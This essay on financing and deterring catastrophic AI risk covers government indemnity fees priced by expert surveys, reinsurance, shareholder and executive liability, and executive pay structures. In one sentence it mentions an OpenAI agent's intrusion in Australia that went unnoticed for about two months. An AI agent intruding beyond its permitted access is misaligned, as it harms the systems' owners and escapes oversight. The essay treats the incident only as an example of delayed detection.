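*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory programme for disasters that no industry could pay for. The government would take over a developer's liability for such disasters in return for a fee paid beforehand. Developers would pay for each training run above a certain size, so the fee would also cover accidents during testing.

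A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and surveyed experts would estimate its probability. If a training run had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10tn of harm, the fee would be $1bn.

The fee works as a tax on expected harm, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. If the company in the opening example took the $0.5bn precaution, its fee would fall by $0.8bn, just as its premium would with an insurer that could check precautions. The company would therefore take the precaution even if its owners had little equity. Because the developer pays before anything goes wrong, the incentive doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay afterwards. The incentive would work even for the risk of human extinction, though the fee could not compensate the victims.

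The fee gives developers an incentive to take precautions only if doing so lowers it. Trout criticises the old federal indemnity fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so safer operation didn't reduce them. But he recommends basing his own fee on the amount of computing in a training run, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods, which could create the same problem. Developers would then have a reason to train smaller models but not to make them safer. They might even take less care than before, because the government would be paying for their disasters. Trout also mentions individual fees for developers, which would avoid this problem if the experts could see what precautions each developer had taken.

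### How the survey would reward honesty

Experts normally have little to gain from answering a survey carefully, and nobody can check a forecast of a disaster that may never happen. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Experts answer each question and also predict how others will answer. They are then paid more for answers that are more common than the group predicted.

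For example, the survey might ask whether a training run has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 30% | +0.41 |
| No | 80% | 70% | −0.13 |

The method encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will expect more colleagues to agree than an expert who believes it is low. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how common her opinion is, and expects to score best by giving it. This holds only if she also expects most others to answer honestly.

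Developers have a strong reason to answer the survey falsely. A false answer that cut a $1bn fee by a tenth would save the developer $100m, far more than a survey would normally pay. Trout suggests offering much larger rewards, or leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. With the second option, a developer could still exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models to raise their fees. He would therefore make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers, and would fine anyone who colluded.

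A survey can be wrong even if every expert answers honestly. If most of them share the same mistaken belief, the method pays them for reporting it. Few independent experts will know what is happening inside a developer's unreleased systems, so the people with the best information would also have the strongest reason to hide it. Trout says the method needs more testing.

### Spending the fees on safety research

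Trout proposes spending part of the fees on safety research that benefits every developer. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money using a formula called quadratic financing, which takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the result.

If one developer gives a project $100m, the project receives $100m and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $25m each, the square roots add up to 20, which is squared to give $400m, including $300m from the government. The formula gives more to projects with broad support because each developer is most likely to underfund research that helps many of them.

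It also gives developers a reason to cheat. A developer that secretly split its $100m among four contributors would bring in the same $300m, so the government would have to verify who was really paying.

### Federal reinsurance and terrorism insurance

Other proposals would have the government support private insurers instead of dealing directly with developers. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for frequent smaller losses, and, for the worst disasters, federal reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy to cover their own losses.

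Trout and colleagues also want the government to cover only the losses that exceed private funds, but they would use an industry mutual for catastrophes. A pool seems better suited to catastrophes than to frequent losses, which insurers can learn to price for each developer separately. Sharing frequent losses could let a careless developer pass them on to careful ones.

The main American precedent for federal reinsurance is the terrorism insurance programme that Congress created in 2002. Trout and colleagues report that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150bn in today's money, only $56bn of it from loss of life and property. Frightened consumers caused much of the rest. The damage spread further when insurers stopped covering terrorism. Airlines grounded planes, and builders stopped work because their lenders required insurance.

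Under terms that Congress set in 2019, an insurer pays for terrorism losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the covered types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the remainder, but total losses above $100bn are not covered. An insurer with $5bn of such premiums and $3bn of terrorism claims would pay $1.4bn, and the government would pay $1.6bn.

Insurers pay nothing for this protection in advance, though the government can recover some of the cost afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They contrast it with Price-Anderson, which has earned the government a modest surplus from fees.

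Free government reinsurance would be a bad approach for AI because an insurer would have no reason to charge developers for disasters that the government would pay for. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government require premiums and security measures in exchange for reinsurance. The government could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models, which might show dangers that no private insurer could detect.

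### Would an expected rescue weaken these schemes?

Governments cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help. Trout calls the resulting loss of caution "charity hazard". A rescue could be a bailout, favourable loans, government contracts or free emergency services. He found little sign of such charity after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, though the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response, even if they later repaid the cost.

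The government can compensate victims without protecting the developer's owners. If it pays the victims and takes over their claims against the developer, the owners still lose their money. A rescue that preserves the owners' shares is more harmful because it weakens their incentive to take precautions. Owners with $70bn at stake would take the $0.5bn precaution if they expected no rescue, because it would save them an expected $0.56bn. If they saw an even chance that the government would save half their investment, the expected saving would fall to $0.42bn, which is less than the precaution costs, and they would skip it.

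Shared liability is especially vulnerable to the expectation of a bailout, because a government that would let A fail might still step in if A's disaster was about to bankrupt every other developer. If B expected the government to pay its $97bn bill, it would have little reason to monitor A. If federal reinsurance were voluntary, developers that expected a free rescue would have no reason to pay for it, so any such scheme would have to make the premiums compulsory.

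A disaster might also turn the public against AI and lead governments to crack down on developers instead of rescuing them. But developers would have to judge beforehand which was more likely, and those that governments see as essential to national security have more reason to expect a rescue.

The prospect of a rescue weakens indemnity fees least, because a developer cannot recover a fee by being rescued later. The political pressure would come earlier, when the government set the fee. The federal flood insurance programme, for example, charged many homeowners much less than their risk justified, and Congress cancelled $16bn of the programme's debt in 2017. A developer important enough to expect a rescue might also have the influence to obtain a low fee.

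## Could shareholders and executives be made to pay directly?

A capital requirement makes owners put more money into a company, but they still cannot lose more than they put in. A legislature could let victims claim against the shareholders' other wealth, or against the executives who decide how carefully to build a model. American bank shareholders had this kind of personal liability for more than a century.

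### Double liability

Under double liability, the shareholders of a failed bank could owe its depositors and other creditors up to the par value of their shares, which was the sum originally paid in for each share. Someone with a $100 share lost the $100 and might have to pay up to another $100. Senator John Sherman, who helped design the national banking system of 1864, said the rule was meant to keep a bank's owners and directors out of "hazardous operations".

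In the earlier example of a bank with assets of 100, the owners prefer a gamble to safe loans unless their equity exceeds 12. With double liability, they prefer the safe loans once equity exceeds 6, because a failed gamble would cost them the 6 in the bank and another 6 from their own pockets. At a typical bank, only about half of the equity was paid-in capital, which would put the threshold at 8.

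Double liability doesn't give a bank a bigger cushion against losses, though. A bank with equity of 6 becomes insolvent after losing 6, while a bank with 12 survives. The extra money also tended to arrive late, because shareholders had to sell other property to raise it. But shareholders kept the use of that money unless the bank failed.

The law made it hard for shareholders to escape liability by selling their shares. Those who sold after the bank got into trouble remained liable, and in some states a seller could be liable for up to a year if the buyer could not pay.

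### Did double liability make banks safer?

The early studies found different effects of limited liability on bank risk. Benjamin Esty (1998) found that, among 84 listed banks in California, Illinois and Missouri in the early twentieth century, the value of assets and shares swung more when shareholders had ordinary limited liability. Richard Grossman (2001) compared states from 1892 to 1930 and found that those with limited liability had more bank failures in normal years but fewer during banking crises. State totals can hide large differences between banks, such as in their size and where they lent.

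Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, followed about 4,200 individual banks through the Great Depression, up to February 1933. They paired six states that had limited liability with neighbouring states that had double liability, and compared state-regulated banks of similar size in the same Federal Reserve district. The limited-liability banks did worse:

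| Outcome | How much more likely at limited-liability banks |
|---|---|
| Any form of distress | 29% |
| Closing permanently | 20% |
| Being taken over by another bank | 69% |

Takeovers count as distress because most rescued a bank that had lost much of its capital. To rule out local economic shocks, the researchers also compared nationally regulated banks in the same states, which all had double liability, and the results held.

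Shareholders paid the extra money only after a bank had failed, so the money could not have kept the bank open. The difference must come from how people behaved before the failure. Owners facing double liability may have lent more carefully, or gambled less after the first losses. But depositors may also have trusted those banks more and been slower to withdraw their money. AI developers have no depositors, so only the effect on owners would apply to them.

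Evidence from New England bears more directly on the people who make the decisions. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied new marriage laws that shielded some of a couple's property from a banker's creditors. The laws protected only bankers who married after the laws took effect, so bankers in the same state could have different amounts to lose. Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

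These bankers ran small firms and knew their borrowers. Even so, this is better evidence than most that people take more care when their own household's wealth is at stake.

### Why America gave up the rule

Double liability disappeared soon after 1933, for reasons that had little to do with whether it worked. Many shareholders received bills during the Depression, when they were already short of money, and many had played no part in running the bank, so the bills caused a political backlash. Federal deposit insurance and closer supervision then seemed to make the rule unnecessary.

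A similar rule for AI might not last beyond its first use either. After a disaster, pension savers who had never chosen to invest in AI would receive bills, probably while their other investments were falling. If shareholders expected Congress to cancel the bills, they would have less reason to demand that AI developers be careful.

For a newly listed developer, the law could base shareholders' liability on the money that investors have paid in. Par value would not work, because for modern American shares it is often a tiny fraction of a cent. If the total included Anthropic's share offering and the shares its suppliers agreed to buy, its shareholders could owe nearly $250bn on top of losing the company.

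A division that is legally part of a large technology company has no shareholders of its own, and victims can already claim against everything the company owns. If the division is instead a separate subsidiary, double liability would make the parent pay the amount it invested a second time, which might be a small sum.

### Unlimited liability in proportion to shares

Hansmann and Kraakman would end limited liability for shareholders when a company harms strangers. Lenders and suppliers could still claim only against the company, because they can protect themselves by contract. If the company did not pay victims in full, they could claim the rest from its shareholders, each liable in proportion to their shares.

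Partners in an ordinary partnership face a harsher rule, under which any of them may have to pay the whole debt. Suppose a fire at a hotel company does $200m more damage than the company can pay for, and a rich investor owns 5% of the shares. He could owe $200m under the partnership rule, but would owe only $10m under a proportionate rule.

In the opening example, owners with $10bn at stake skipped a $0.5bn precaution against a $100bn accident. If they were liable for the full $100bn and could pay it, the precaution would save them $0.8bn on average and they would take it. A regulator would not have to estimate the harm in advance to set a capital requirement.

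Lenders and suppliers would be paid first under this proposal. In the earlier example of a $1tn developer that closed after a disaster, they would take everything that was left, and the shareholders would owe the victims the full amount:

| Harm | Owed by someone who held $10,000 of shares before the disaster |
|---|---|
| $500bn | $5,000 |
| $5tn | $50,000 |
| $16tn | $160,000 |

Hansmann and Kraakman thought even a catastrophic judgment was unlikely to exceed a listed company's value by more than about five times. With a judgment that large, an investor with 5% of her savings in the company would lose that stake and another 25% of her savings. Harm on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic would take 80% of her savings, and many shareholders would go bankrupt before the victims were fully compensated.

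Small shareholders cannot tell executives how to test a model, but Hansmann and Kraakman expect the share price to influence executives instead. If investors had to pay for disasters, they would pay less for shares in a careless developer, and executives care about the share price. Hansmann and Kraakman add that if shareholders' lack of control were a good reason to spare them the damages the company leaves unpaid, it would be an equally good reason to spare the company from paying any damages.

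California imposed proportionate unlimited liability on shareholders from 1849 to 1931, and its economy grew. England had almost 1,000 companies with unlimited liability by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders. This history shows that people will buy shares under such a rule, but not that the rule prevents accidents, because accidents that could ruin a large company were rare at the time.

### Collecting from shareholders

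To collect from shareholders, a court would have to bill a huge number of people. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that this is feasible because institutions owned 45% of American shares by 1990, and bankruptcy officials routinely collect debts from thousands of customers. Shareholders who contested a bill and lost would have to pay the cost of collecting it.

In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki expects proportionate liability to require thousands of lawsuits. He would instead hold liable whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, even if they owned no shares. Victims could then usually bring a single case. This would work well against the parent of an AI subsidiary, which is easy to identify and has plenty of money, but less well against a newly listed developer controlled by a founder or charity that has far less money than all the shareholders together.

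Foreign shareholders are harder to collect from, because courts in their own countries may refuse to enforce an American judgment. A country that protected them could attract dangerous companies, which would then undercut their rivals. The United States could bar such companies from dangerous business on its territory, or require a bond or insurance first. That is a strong threat to a developer that needs American customers, but it doesn't help collect from a foreign fund that owns 10% of an American developer.

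Shareholders might also sell to people who could not pay. Here the law has to choose the date on which liability attaches:

| Liable shareholders | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those who held shares when the harm occurred | Some harm builds up over decades, and nobody can say when it occurred |
| Those who hold shares when a court gives judgment | Everyone can sell to someone with no money before then |
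| Those who held shares when managers learned that claims were very likely | Managers may delay finding out |

Hansmann and Kraakman prefer the last of these, but would use an earlier date if victims sue or the company dissolves first. People who bought shares after that date would owe nothing for the earlier harm, so trading could continue. But OpenAI took about two months to notice its agent's intrusion in Australia, and under this rule anyone who sold their shares during that time would have escaped liability.

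Investors could also try to avoid liability by holding risky shares through a company with no other assets. Hansmann and Kraakman would let victims pursue the owners of that company. But an investor might instead pay a foreign bank for any gains on the shares without owning them. To reach these investors, the law would have to treat such contracts as ownership.

### Costs to share trading

Under the partnership rule, every shareholder would need to know how rich the others were, because a poor shareholder would leave more for the rich ones to pay. That would make it very difficult to trade shares among millions of strangers. A proportionate rule avoids this, since a shareholder's bill depends only on how many shares she owns.

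Cautious investors would still avoid large stakes in dangerous companies, which could weaken oversight, since large shareholders are often the ones who watch managers most closely. Hansmann and Kraakman expect this loss to be small compared with the benefit of making risky companies pay for the harm they do. They also expect investors to protect themselves by owning shares in many different companies. That works for an oil spill or a hotel fire, but a large AI disaster could cut the value of many technology companies at once, just when shareholders had to pay for the damage.

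Unlimited liability would change little for an AI division of a company rich enough to pay several hundred billion dollars. It would mainly stop the parent from moving dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. To work, the rule has to cover all shareholders. A parent could escape a rule limited to wholly owned subsidiaries by selling 5% of the shares to the public. If the rule covered only corporate shareholders, the parent could sell the entire subsidiary to individuals.

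### Stock options in a well-capitalised company

Executives decide whether to delay a model, and their pay may reward them for going ahead even when shareholders would lose. Johnson (2025) complains in *Written testimony of Simon Johnson* that banks pay executives according to return on equity without adjusting it for risk. These executives collect large bonuses in good years, and governments protect them from the worst of the bad years.

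More equity does not solve this. Suppose a developer has no debt and its shares trade at $100. If it tests a new model carefully, the shares will be worth $110. If it rushes, there is a 90% chance that the shares will be worth $120 and a 10% chance that a disaster will make them worthless. The table compares three ways to pay an executive. A stock option lets her buy a share later at today's price, so it pays out only if the price rises.

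| Form of pay | Careful plan | Rushed plan, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One share | $110 | $108 |
| One option to buy a share at $100 | $10 | $18 |
| A promise of $100, paid only if the company survives | $100 | $90 |

Shareholders prefer the careful plan, but an executive paid in options prefers to rush. If rushing works, she gains $20, and if it fails, she loses only the $10 she would have made from the careful plan. The company has as much equity as possible, but that doesn't affect her choice.

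An option granted when the share price was much lower behaves more like a share. An option to buy at $10 would be worth $100 under the careful plan and $99 under the rushed one. At a newly listed developer whose value has risen sharply, old options may therefore do little to encourage risk-taking. Options granted after the listing, at the market price, reward it the most.

Some pay encourages risk-taking for a reason. Executives' careers depend on one company, so they may be more cautious than shareholders, who own shares in many. Companies use stock options partly to offset this caution.

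Executives of an AI division usually receive shares in the parent company. If the division accounts for 5% of the parent's value, an executive with $10m of shares loses only $0.5m when the division becomes worthless, unless the parent also has to pay damages.

### Deferred pay, clawbacks and debt-like pay

A company can defer part of an executive's pay for several years and cancel it if something goes wrong. With a clawback, the company pays first and demands the money back later. Deferral is easier to enforce than a clawback, because an executive who has already been paid may have spent the money or moved it out of reach.

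American stock exchanges have required listed companies to have clawback policies since 2023, but the requirement covers only bonuses based on incorrect accounts. A developer that reported its profits correctly and caused a disaster would not have to recover any bonuses. A clawback for AI would need a different trigger, such as a finding that an executive had released a model against the advice of its testers.

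The $100 promise in the table is debt-like pay. Like a lender, the executive gains nothing extra if the company does brilliantly and loses everything if it fails. For this reason, the Squam Lake group of economists recommended in 2010 that banks withhold a fixed part of executives' pay. Aldunate and colleagues cite later research by Sjoerd van Bekkum that found less risk-taking at banks whose managers held more debt-like claims.

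In the example, an executive with one option needs more than $80 of debt-like pay to prefer the careful plan. The amount rises steeply as disasters become rarer. If rushing had a 1% chance of disaster instead of 10%, she would need more than $980.

At 1%, shareholders would prefer to rush too, since their shares would be worth $118.80 on average instead of $110. Rushing is the wrong choice for society if the disaster would harm outsiders far more than the company, and paying executives in shares would not help. Aldunate and colleagues point to several studies in which bankers whose interests matched those of shareholders with limited liability took excessive risks and hid losses.

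Debt-like pay in a newly listed developer should rank behind victims' claims, or executives would compete with victims for the company's money. If the developer is a division of a larger company, a promise of later pay that depends on the parent's survival is almost as safe as cash, so the parent would have to cancel it after defined failures in the division. The pay should also be deferred for longer than harm takes to come to light, which could be many years for a model that people can download.

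### Bonds that convert or disappear

Some banks issue bonds that turn into shares, or that the bank no longer has to repay, when a defined event occurs, usually a fall in the bank's capital ratio below a set level. This reduces the bank's debt and raises its equity without anyone putting in new money during a crisis.

A developer could issue bonds with a different trigger, such as an official finding that its system had caused at least $1bn of damage. The money behind a catastrophe bond sits in a safe account, but the developer would have spent the proceeds of these bonds, so victims would benefit only because there would be fewer other creditors. In the example of the developer that closed, victims received $64bn of the $90bn they shared with suppliers. If $20bn of the company's secured loans had been bonds of this kind, victims would have received about $79bn.

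The terms also affect how careful the owners are. Suppose a disaster leaves a developer's shares worth $30bn, with $20bn of these bonds still to repay:

| What happens to the bonds | Old owners have | Bondholders have |
|---|---|---|
| The developer repays them | $30bn | $20bn |
| They are written off | $50bn | $0 |
| They turn into 40% of the shares | $30bn | $20bn |
| They turn into 60% of the shares | $20bn | $30bn |

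Writing off a developer's bonds after a disaster rewards its owners by cancelling the developer's debt, though the risk of a write-off gives bondholders a reason to charge a careless developer more interest. Converting the bonds into 60% of the shares punishes the owners, but bondholders would profit from the disaster and have no reason to prevent it. A law could avoid this conflict by making the developer issue new shares to the victims, which would reduce the owners' stake.

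Developers could pay executives partly in write-down bonds, so that the executives would lose money after a serious accident even if the company survived. This version may be more useful for an AI division within a larger company, because the parent could tie the write-down to the division's own actions.

### Limits on profits

Another approach is to limit how much people can gain from a gamble. If the option in the earlier table paid at most $10, it would be worth $10 under the careful plan and $9 under the rushed one, so the executive would choose the careful plan.

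When OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped the return of its first investors at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the profit-making arm. OpenAI said in December 2024 that investors providing very large sums wanted conventional shares, and it removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025.

A cap on investors' returns changes their decisions only if they have a realistic chance of exceeding it. Suppose investors can earn 10 times their money by being careful, or take a gamble with a 5% chance of earning 400 times their money and a 95% chance of losing everything. Without a cap, the gamble is worth 20 times their money on average. A cap of 100 times reduces that to five, so they choose to be careful. But if the gamble offered a 20% chance of earning 100 times their money, the cap would make no difference.

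Anthropic was worth more than $1tn at its share offering, so investors who bought then would make 100 times their money only if the company became worth more than $100tn. A cap on investors' returns from a newly listed developer would have to be far lower than that to have any effect, and would make it harder to raise the equity that absorbs losses. The parent of an AI division could avoid a cap by charging the division more for computers or staff, which would shift profit out of the division.

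### Personal liability for executives and directors

In the Common Dreams article that proposed licences for AI developers, Sachs asks Congress to consider making executives and directors civilly and criminally liable after a catastrophic failure if they certified a model as safe without due care or overrode safety findings. Neither the company nor its insurers could pay on their behalf. Companies normally cover their directors' liability, and a director who is fully covered has no money at stake.

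An executive could never cover the damage from a catastrophe, but personal liability might still affect her decisions, because the company pays for precautions and she bears only her share of the cost. In the opening example, the $0.5bn precaution reduced the owners' expected loss by $0.08bn, so its net cost to them was $0.42bn. An executive with 0.1% of the shares would bear $0.42m of that. If a disaster would also cost her $100m of her other wealth, the precaution would save her $0.8m on average, so she would take it. A founder with 1% of the shares would bear $4.2m, and would take the precaution only with more than $525m of other wealth at risk.

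Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that making managers personally liable could replace shareholder liability. They expected many managers to resign or to spend too much on safety. An executive with no shares, for example, would approve any precaution at the company's expense, however wasteful. Others might take the job for a very high salary, knowing they could never pay the damages. The threat of prison would still deter these people, but a court would need proof of what they had known and done.

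Sachs's version would punish carelessness rather than every bad outcome, so a careful executive would have less reason to resign. But executives who are liable for overriding safety findings may prefer not to have any in writing. The law would therefore need to require outside tests and written reports, and to name the executive who must read them. Naming the executive matters most in a large technology company, where the head of the AI division, the chief executive and the board could each say that someone else had approved the release.
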